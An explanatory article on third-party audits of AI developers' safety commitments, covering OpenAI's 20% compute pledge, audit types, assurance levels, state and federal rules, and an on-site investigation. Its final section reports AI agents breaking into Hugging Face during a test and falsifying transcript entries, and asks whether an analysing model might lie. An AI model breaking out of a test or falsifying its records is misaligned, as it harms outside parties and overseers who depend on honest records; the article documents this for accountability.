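# On-site audits of AI developers' safety commitments and compute use

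## What an on-site audit of an AI developer checks

In an on-site audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, outside auditors examine the company on its premises or inside its computer systems, against criteria stated in advance. They might read the minutes of the meeting that approved a model's release, interview the researchers who tested the model, or count processors in a data centre. Companies in many industries already open their books and systems to financial auditors and security testers on confidential terms. AI developers have only begun to do the same for safety, and most of what an auditor could hold them to is promises made in contracts, published safety policies or blog posts.

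### The 20% pledge

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, put a number on one of those promises in July 2023, when it formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute here means computing power, in practice time on the specialised processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models.

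The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group and moved its roughly 25 remaining members elsewhere. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six anonymous sources who knew the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20%. It had an ordinary compute budget, revised quarterly, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra GPU time between revisions ("flex" compute). OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. These accounts deserve some caution because the sources were anonymous, the company had just dissolved the team, and the sources disagreed about when the trouble began. But Leike had also written publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute".

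Two months later, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate the promised 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what percentage that research actually received (Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise by allocating the 20% to safety-related research "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024).

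Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it broke its promise, partly because of secrecy and partly because it is unclear what the 20% was a percentage of. "Secured to date" might mean only the GPUs that OpenAI had running in July 2023, or it might include those on order, and the announcement contained no total for either. The base date also matters. OpenAI promised much less than "20% of its computing resources", because 20% of the 2023 stock becomes a smaller share of the total as the company buys more machines.

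The pledge also left its timetable unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 GPUs (an invented round number), using 20,000 of them for safety research for four years would come to about 700 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour. Using 5,000 would come to about 175 million. Both readings fit OpenAI's published sentence. If the bulk was due in the fourth year, an auditor who found 1% in May 2024 would have had no breach to report, because the four years do not end until July 2027.

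The numerator is also poorly defined. In the announcement, OpenAI committed the compute to superintelligence alignment, with the new team as its main bet and many other teams contributing. In its reply to the senators, it described the purpose as "safety-related research", a broader category that makes the commitment easier to meet. The announcement also didn't commit OpenAI to publishing a count of the hours used or give any outsider the right to check.

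The pledge is no longer in force, and no similar pledge seems to have replaced it. A limited search of company statements and press coverage up to December 2026 found no developer that currently pledges a measurable share of its compute to safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, likewise records no public quantitative safety plan for OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This is the company's own estimate of a running cost and is unrelated to the 20% in the research pledge.

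Other measurable commitments are stated in dollars or weeks. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that it had decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch. A grant's recipient can confirm that the money arrived, but confirming that nobody started a training run for six weeks requires someone with access to the developer's site, or at least to its systems.

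### Scientific and compliance audits

An auditor checking OpenAI's 20% pledge would have had to find out whether the compute went where OpenAI said it would and, separately, whether the research done with it was any good.

A compliance audit checks whether an organisation met the obligations in a contract, a law or its own published policy. In a scientific audit, subject experts check whether the organisation did the technical work it claims and whether the results hold up.

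| | Scientific audit | Compliance audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the work happen, and do the results support the conclusion? | Did the developer do what it had bound itself to do? |
| Evidence | Test code, raw outputs, experiment logs, repeat runs | Agreements, approvals, dated records, invoices, usage logs |
| Expertise | Researchers who could have done the work themselves | Auditors, lawyers and accountants, with technical help |
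| Form of finding | A reasoned judgement of how well the evidence supports the claim | Met, partly met or not met, clause by clause |
| Remedy | Redo the test, or correct or withdraw the claim | Cure the breach, repay, renegotiate or accept a penalty |

One document can call for both. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company now writes "safety cases" before reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable, as reported in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. A safety case is a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. If OpenAI bound itself to write one each time, a compliance auditor would check that the document was dated before the run started. Somebody else would have to read the argument and decide whether it is sound.

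Three hypothetical cases show how well the distinction between compliance and scientific audits holds. In the first, a developer's policy requires it to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it. The developer runs the test on time, the right executive signs the result, and the paperwork is complete. But the test consisted of multiple-choice questions, and the testers gave the model no tools, so a low score reveals little about how much the model could help a determined attacker. The compliance audit finds no violation. The scientific audit concludes that the test cannot support the claim that the model is safe to release, and that the developer needs a better test. The distinction depends heavily on the policy's wording, though. If the policy had required an "adequate" test, the compliance auditor would have had to ask a scientist what "adequate" means before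 completing the audit.

A government agency might pay for a safety study that is due in March but finished in June. The study may be scientifically sound, with careful methods and a result that other researchers reproduce, but finishing it late is still a breach of contract. The agency may waive the breach, cut the final payment or extend the term. How much the delay matters depends on what the study was for. If the developer released the model in April, for example, it did so without the study's evidence.

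The last case is compute that a funder granted for safety research and the developer used to train a product. This is a compliance failure, and the remedy is to restore the hours or pay for them, but detecting it requires scientific judgment. Usage logs show which project a job ran under, and a project name is weak evidence of what the job was for. OpenAI's 2023 announcement listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer, among the current techniques for alignment. Developers use the same technique to make chatbots more pleasant to use. Someone who understands the work therefore has to examine the job and judge whether it was safety research or product training.

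A developer can also produce sound safety research while failing to meet a compute commitment. Kahn reports that the Superalignment team published research in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. A scientific auditor could have found that paper sound while a compliance auditor found that the team had received a fraction of its promised compute.

### Audits, evaluations, self-reports and investigations

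*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading developer as having two parts. A third party rigorously verifies the company's safety and security claims, and it evaluates the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep and secure access to non-public information. This access separates an audit from most current outside scrutiny of AI companies, which relies on public documents and publicly available products.

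A model evaluation measures what an AI system does when testers give it tasks. Even an excellent evaluation can miss most of what an audit looks for, because an audit examines the organisation that runs the model. No test of a chatbot would have revealed how OpenAI divided up its GPUs. Brundage and colleagues add that harm can arise from a model the company uses only internally, and that weak governance or poorly secured hardware can undermine the safety of a model that passed every test.

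In a self-report, the company supplies both the claim and the evidence. OpenAI recently published figures for how well successive models predict text, which it offered as a step towards a common measure of progress. The figures may well be accurate, but according to InfoCom, they come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Some self-reports are too vague to check even with access. In *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it devotes "much of" its internal alignment effort to methods that scale with capability. An auditor with every log in the company could not determine whether this was true without first agreeing what counts as "much".

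Investigators start from an incident or an allegation and try to establish what happened and who was responsible, as Kahn did in his reporting. Auditors start from a list of criteria and may find nothing wrong. A for-cause audit is closer to an investigation because it is prompted by a suspicion rather than a schedule, but the auditor still measures the organisation against obligations that existed beforehand.

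### How far public evidence reaches

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest picture of how much a diligent outsider could find out without any access. It scored 16 companies on a set of promises broader than OpenAI's. The White House secured these eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. They cover such things as testing by outside attackers, protection of model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and research on risks to society.

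Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, for 480 scores in total. A company earned a point only if its own material, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute much of this disagreement, which is fairly high for yes-or-no questions, to the vague wording of the commitments.

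The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Scores on individual commitments varied even more. Marking AI-generated audio and images came out at 92.2%, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Security of model weights averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. (The results section also gives 22.9% for that average, which cannot be right: with 11 zeros and a top score of 66.7%, the average could not exceed 20.8%.)

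The 17% reflects published evidence and does not measure security itself. A zero means that the researchers did not find enough published evidence. The company may do nothing, or it may sensibly keep quiet about its defences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell these apart.

The points that companies did earn have the opposite weakness. OpenAI received credit for advancing AI safety research. Kahn's sources had already said that OpenAI was giving its main long-term safety team far too little compute, but the study excluded press reports and leaks so that companies would control their own scores through what they published. The point is defensible because OpenAI did publish safety research, but the study could not determine how much of the promised effort went into it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment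 and that companies publish reports on what they did. This would reduce vagueness a good deal, but companies would still choose the evidence.

### What being on site adds, and what it costs

The records that would settle whether OpenAI kept its 20% pledge almost certainly existed, since the company had quarterly compute budgets and executives had answered the requests for flex compute. An on-site auditor could have read the originals instead of a summary written for the purpose, and could have asked for the quarter that the summary left out.

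Interviews supply information that the records lack. Kahn learned from a person that the team never found out how to count the 20%, and this may not appear in any document. Access to live systems lets the auditor choose the sample. She can pick a job that is running on the cluster that morning, ask its owner what it is for, and look at the code. Inspecting physical equipment helps verify the total, since even a perfect log of one data centre is of little use if the company has another that the log does not cover. One way to check for this is to compare the machines on the floor with the inventory.

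Companies are also willing to show more to auditors who are on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team might see the most sensitive material only on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They list model internals, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews among the things auditors may need, and a developer seems unlikely to provide all of that remotely.

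The same access has drawbacks. Engineers spend time explaining their systems to auditors instead of building or securing them. Each additional person who can reach model weights or security plans increases the risk of a leak. Access usually comes through a private contract, which gives the developer leverage over the auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. A change to a model or its surrounding software can also make findings outdated within days or weeks.

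Staff may withhold information in interviews unless the terms of the audit protect them. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their jobs or equity, and the company's exit agreements at the time barred departing employees from criticising it. An auditor who interviews staff in a glass-walled room at their employer's office may learn less than a journalist does by phone.

On-site access does not rule out deception. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusions. Auditors could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

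## Auditing a developer against its published safety rules

Most of an AI developer's promises about dangerous models are in its safety framework, a published policy for managing the risks its models pose. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) report in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that 12 companies had published one by May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The frameworks mostly deal with catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, enables a large cyberattack or escapes its developer's control. Typically, the developer defines a dangerous level of capability, tests whether new models have reached it, and applies stronger safeguards if they have.

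From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The Act lists ten topics that the framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer. The list is a fair guide to what a framework contains. A developer must describe how it sets and tests its thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews the thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, the use of recognised standards, how it updates the framework, and the risks from its internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

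### From a clause to a criterion

To test a commitment, an auditor needs a specific obligation, a record that would prove the company met it, someone to interview, and a description of what would count as a breach. Many sentences in real frameworks supply none of these. In 2025, Anthropic's framework stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Homewood and colleagues identify this clause as one that Anthropic could replace with an if-then commitment specifying when it must seek such input.

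A hypothetical replacement could read, "If a model scores within 10% of a danger threshold, we will obtain written comments from two outside experts before deciding." This would be much easier to audit because it includes a condition and a number.

| | Anthropic's 2025 wording | Invented replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | None: the company may consult experts or not | Obtain two sets of written comments before the decision, if the score is within 10% |
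| Record | Emails with experts, if any exist | Dated test scores, both sets of comments, the signed decision |
| Person to interview | The executive who made the decision | That executive, the person who ran the test, and both experts |
| Breach | Nothing would count | A missing set of comments, or comments dated after the decision |

The interviews with the experts matter because the experts don't work for the company and can confirm when they received the test results and whether they saw all of them. If an expert received a two-page summary on the afternoon of the decision, that would technically satisfy the clause, but the auditor should still report it.

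Even the better clause applies only if the score is high, so a weak test that keeps scores low also keeps the experts out. Homewood and colleagues leave this problem to what they call an adequacy review, which examines whether a framework and a company's implementation of it are good enough to contain the risk. This review is mostly a job for scientific auditors.

### Six decisions in a compliance review

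Homewood and colleagues work out how a company could hire outsiders to check whether it follows its own safety framework. They call this a review rather than an audit because "audit" usually implies a legal obligation and a more formal process. The AI companies Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews when the paper was written. A company that wants a review has to answer six questions, and Homewood and colleagues sketch a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each.

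| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| What do they see? | High-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes | Those, plus records of procedures and staff interviews | All of that, plus daily operations and technical systems |
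| How do they assess it? | Grade the framework's sentences as they stand | Use a short list of specific controls | Use a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The public gets the overall result, key stakeholders a summary | The public gets a summary, key stakeholders the details |
| What if the company fails? | No work stops | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until a wider set of key areas complies |
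| When? | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Choosing a reviewer is awkward because no existing kind of firm has all the skills needed. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly on everything except knowledge of AI, which they rate "low". Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities, have that knowledge but had never done a compliance review. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, but the gap they describe is plausible, and pairing two firms is the obvious way to fill it. Pairing would complicate the contract and make it less clear who answers for a mistake. Law firms are good at interviewing people, and legal privilege can keep their findings confidential, which may appeal to the company but is not much use to the public.

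Evidence matters more than anything else in the table. Under the minimalist option, reviewers would read documents about how the company intends to govern itself. Homewood and colleagues concede that a reviewer who sees only these may miss gaps in compliance. For example, board minutes might well omit OpenAI's refusals of flex compute. A reviewer would be more likely to find them in request tickets and approval emails, which only the more ambitious option includes, or to hear about them in a staff interview.

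A reviewer can assess the evidence by grading each sentence of the company's safety framework directly, which takes little effort but doesn't clarify vague sentences. For serious reviews, Homewood and colleagues favour a control framework, in which the company states an objective and lists specific, checkable measures (controls) that support it. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls. In their mock example, the objective is that a model's safety case stays accurate after release. It has five controls, each of which a reviewer can check with a yes or no: two named monitors, an escalation procedure for the engineer on call, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each release.

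A company could score five out of five here and still have a flawed safety case, because the monitors might not understand the argument or the quarterly reviewers might overlook the threat that matters. The controls are useful evidence, but only that someone is maintaining the document.

A third method grades how mature each process is on a scale from "reactive" to "optimized", with the middle level as the usual target for companies. Homewood and colleagues think a multi-level scale is more than a compliance review needs, since compliance requires only one passing level.

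The options for responding to a failed review are weaker than they look. A company that promises to delay a release until "key areas" comply would, sensibly, define those areas beforehand. But Homewood and colleagues also let the company decide where it has failed by choosing which findings it agrees with, so a company under pressure to launch could reject findings that would be expensive to fix. A firmer version would let the company contest a finding before someone with no stake in the release date.

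Annual reviews are standard in other industries, but staff may behave better when they know a reviewer is coming. Tying the review to a model release would make this an advantage, because staff would then behave best when the risk is highest. Companies are likely to resist, since a late review would delay the launch.

Homewood and colleagues consider both the minimalist and the more ambitious packages feasible for a leading developer's first review. The minimalist one may be a reasonable way for a company to practise, but it would give outsiders almost no reason for confidence, since they would learn only that an accounting firm had read some documents. Much of the evidence that reviews improve compliance comes from other settings, such as research showing that employees perform better when they expect an audit.

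### What an internal audit function can supply

A developer can also have its own staff conduct audits, through a team independent of the people it checks. Internal auditors know where the records are and which procedures people actually follow. Because they are there all year, they can look into problems within a week. Homewood and colleagues suggest running an internal review before the external one, so that the company fixes simple problems first and the external auditors need less time. The external auditors can then use the internal report as a source and check whether the company dealt with the problems its own staff found.

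Internal auditors can't give outsiders a reason to believe them. The company pays their salaries, decides their promotions and may have granted them shares that gain value when a model launches on time. They may also lack an outside firm's experience of risk management in other industries. Homewood and colleagues therefore regard internal and external reviews as complementary.

An internal team's effectiveness depends on who receives its reports. If it reports to the executive in charge of product launches, a finding that would delay a launch goes first to the person with the most reason to suppress it. A committee of directors who don't help run the company is a better recipient. Illinois also requires large developers to let employees who assess or manage serious safety incidents report dangers anonymously. The developer must update these employees monthly on what it has done in response,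 and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in them.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe the auditor's confidence rather than grade the company. An auditor could therefore conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

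At level 1, limited assurance, a small team spends between a few weeks and a few months on a single AI system. The testers send requests to several versions of the model and can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They also see a limited set of internal documents and interview a few key people. They take most of what the company tells them on trust, including its written statements about how it trained the model. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or a glaring mismatch between a policy and the company's documents, but not to establish whether staff follow those documents. The testers also learn little about the rest of the company, which may be running a riskier model internally. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit. They estimate that it costs $300,000 to $600,000, with very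 high uncertainty.

A Level 2 audit, which gives moderate assurance, takes months and covers company practices as well as one or more systems. The auditors read unredacted safety cases, records of release decisions, samples of training and testing logs, and compute allocation records, and they interview staff from several departments. They also rerun a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers are using. This should expose carelessness, cherry-picked test results and rules that people ignore. The auditors still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They could read OpenAI's compute budgets, for example, but would probably have to trust that the budgets were complete. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at this level costs $1 million or more. In January 2026 they expected such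 audits to become practical by the middle of the year, if there was investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

At level 3, high assurance, permanent oversight replaces the visit. A lead auditor stays for several years and brings in specialists. The auditors can inspect the internals of every model, examine any system or decision, and watch the company make choices about training runs and releases. Automated monitoring tracks computing use and alerts them to changes that could invalidate their findings. Someone other than the company must pay them. The audit still depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent, so tampered hardware or collusion between several parties could defeat it.

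Level 4, very high assurance, is for a reader who assumes the company is rich, skilled and trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and suggest that governments might one day need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China. At this level, several audit teams work independently of one another, inspect buildings at short notice and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Hardware produces cryptographic proof of what it has run, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. The reader has to take very little on trust, mainly that nobody has invented a wholly new form of evasion or broken well-studied cryptography.

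Levels 3 and 4 are not yet achievable, for technical and organisational reasons. Level 3 needs compute records that an auditor can verify cryptographically, and Brundage and colleagues describe compute accounting as technically hard to do well. It also needs a way to give auditors access to a company's most valuable models without exposing them to theft. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one secure system for this, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. The missing organisational pieces include a source of funding other than the audited company and a body that inspects the auditors. Level 4 requires everything in level 3 plus trustworthy hardware and, probably, government involvement. The paper gives early 2027 as a possible date for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, if large investments began soon, but marks both dates as uncertain. The estimated cost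 is several million dollars a year.

Only levels 1 and 2 can be used now, and both depend on the company not lying. They are still worth having, since carelessness and sloppy record-keeping can be dangerous even without deceit. But a clean report at either level should do little to reassure a reader who suspects a developer of hiding something.

### What the rules require

Illinois is the only US state so far to require large AI developers to have their safety practices audited. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties without requiring audits. California has since passed two laws about auditors, the European Union relies on its own powers, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies.

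| | Illinois | California | European Union | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer, subject to independence rules | The developer, if it wants an audit | The Commission, which can also evaluate a model itself | The developer |
| What do they check? | Compliance with the state's rules and the developer's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | A model's compliance with EU law, or the risks it poses | Whether internal controls and monitoring work |
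| Who reads the report? | The public and the state, both with redactions | No set audience for findings about a developer | The Commission | A committee of the company's board |
| What follows a bad one? | A possible lawsuit by the state and a fine | No automatic penalty | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It covers "large frontier developers", meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which only the biggest training runs reach. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary but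 may, as a security measure, require the auditor to read it on site and restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses internal controls in detail. The auditor must also state the methods used and the kinds of information seen. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer chooses what to redact, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

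A bad report doesn't trigger a penalty by itself. The attorney general, who alone can sue, would have to bring a case that the developer broke its framework or another part of the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues think a level 2 audit costs roughly the same amount, so a developer penalized for skipping its first audit might save about as much as it lost, leaving aside damage to its reputation.

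The Illinois General Assembly did not say how thorough the audit must be. It referred to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which barely exist for AI safety. One developer might commission three weeks of testing and another six months of interviews and reruns, and both could claim to have met the law. Readers will have to check the methods section of each audit report to see how thorough the audit was.

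California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Its new law on auditors, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The criteria must address their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also set out procedures for suspending or removing them for reasons such as a lapse in cybersecurity. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, likewise describes the verification framework as voluntary.

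Designated organisations will report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to report what they found at a particular company. The main incentive for developers is an audit's value as evidence in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that the developer was audited to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. This may matter more to insurers and general counsels than a $1 million fine.

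A companion law covers the registration of AI auditors. It was chaptered (entered into the state's statute book) on the same day, 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early version that would have required auditors to enrol with the state and meet minimum standards when they carried out audits under state law. Legislators later amended the bill, so the early version is only a guide to its purpose.

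**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require changes or have the model taken off the market, and can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than anything in the American laws, but the Commission may use them when it sees a reason, so they are closer to a for-cause audit than to an annual check.

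Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice. Homewood and colleagues cite the third draft, from early 2025, which recommended that companies assess whether they will adhere to their own frameworks. The Commission can test such a self-assessment, but no outsider has verified it.

**The White House Accord.** President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces much of the text, which commits each company to monitor its models, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, work with "an independent external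 auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

The Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The term "auditor or evaluator" is also broad enough to include a firm that spends two weeks testing a model and never speaks to an employee. The useful part is the board committee, which gives both internal and external auditors someone outside management to report to, though the public will see the results only if a company decides to publish them.

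Federal policy still relied on voluntary measures in late October 2026, judging by Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which describes a "light regulatory approach". The Accord's signatories wrote that it may make sense to put the four steps into law as the technology evolves. Illinois has prepared for federal legislation and will let a developer comply with federal rules instead of the state's if the federal rules require equivalent audits and incident reporting. The Accord seems unlikely to qualify, since none of its four layers deals with reporting incidents to the government.

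### When the developer writes the criteria

A developer writes the rules it will be audited against and can rewrite them when they become inconvenient, so an auditor could spend months confirming only that the company did what it already planned to do. People who favour audits share this concern. Brundage and colleagues list the risk of a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges, and Homewood and colleagues warn of the same outcome where a commitment is so vague that almost any behaviour fits it. Their example is OpenAI's original 2023 framework, in which the company called its own risk thresholds "speculative". It is hard for an auditor to establish a breach when the thresholds are still unsettled.

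Penalties can make the problem worse. A developer in Illinois risks a fine if it breaks a precise promise and risks much less if it makes a vague one, so its lawyers have reason to prefer vague wording. The invented clause about two outside experts would create a legal risk that the 2025 wording, under which Anthropic "may" consult somebody, avoids.

Illinois requires developers to address all ten topics in their frameworks, so they can't respond to an awkward finding by deleting the subject. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An auditor can then compare the versions and ask why the developer changed a threshold a week before a launch. But the 30 days seem to run from the change, so a company could relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and explain itself afterwards. Requiring publication before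 the new rule takes effect would fix that.

Auditors can also refuse to pass a commitment they can't test. Homewood and colleagues suggest that auditors report "cannot determine" where the information is insufficient, and list the commitments that need sharper wording. Publishing that list would embarrass the company, which would have a year to improve the wording before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors set their own measures and judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as company policy. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors already do.

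All of this depends on auditors being willing to displease the developer, which hires them both in Illinois and under the Accord. Developers have also had a say in the rules. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others, by amending the bill to clarify who qualifies as an auditor and what the audit should include. That may have improved the law, since vague qualifications would allow auditors who know nothing about AI.

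The replies work fairly well against vague promises and sudden rewrites, but much less well against a framework that is precise, stable and too lenient. Illinois asks auditors to check whether the developer complied with its framework, but not whether the framework's thresholds are set at the right level. A company could set a threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it, test every model on schedule, keep excellent records and still receive a clean report.

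## Outside assessors at OpenAI in 2026

Judging whether a developer's tests and thresholds are sound requires scientists, and OpenAI let several into its offices in 2026. Three researchers investigated a security incident over the summer, and two of their organisations tested a monitoring system at about the same time. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a new round of on-site work. The outsiders varied widely in what they could see and publish.

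### Six days on site after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running them through a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then invited three outsiders to study what the agents had done: two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, who was under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings and describes in detail how the three worked.

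The researchers had planned to spend two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August, so that it could answer questions about how it had assembled the data, and for two more in the middle of the month, after they noted that the records they had were incomplete. Until the mid-August visit, they thought a word that recurred in the records referred to a phase of a project. It was an agent's name, and they would probably have published the mistake if they had stopped after the first two days.

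By the end, the three assessors had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. To read the transcripts by hand in six days, each assessor would have had to finish about 70 extremely long transcripts a day, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

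The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check properly. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. In a post quoted by Mother Jones, Greenblatt later described such output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The researchers did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it if it had. Using a rival's model would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. A freely downloadable model running on OpenAI's own machines might have worked for a second analysis, though it would probably have been less capable.

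OpenAI also limited the scope to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans for fixing the problems. Within those limits, the evidence was good but incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board the agents used to communicate. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, and the researchers couldn't rule out later, undetected tampering.

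The researchers relied on OpenAI's attestations, or formal statements, for some facts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that the researchers were missing no critical steps from the first ten days of the period, for which they had seen only one transcript.

The publication terms were fairly generous. The researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. According to the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where indicated. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

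OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they say they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure, because METR still needs companies to invite it back.

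All of this was scientific work. The researchers reconstructed what happened and judged how well the evidence supported their account, but they did not assess whether OpenAI had met any obligations. OpenAI had paused a number of tests in early July because of an earlier security problem and approved a restart on 7 July, shortly before the attack. A compliance auditor could have asked who approved the restart, on what evidence, and whether the company's own rules allowed it.

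### The monitoring pilot

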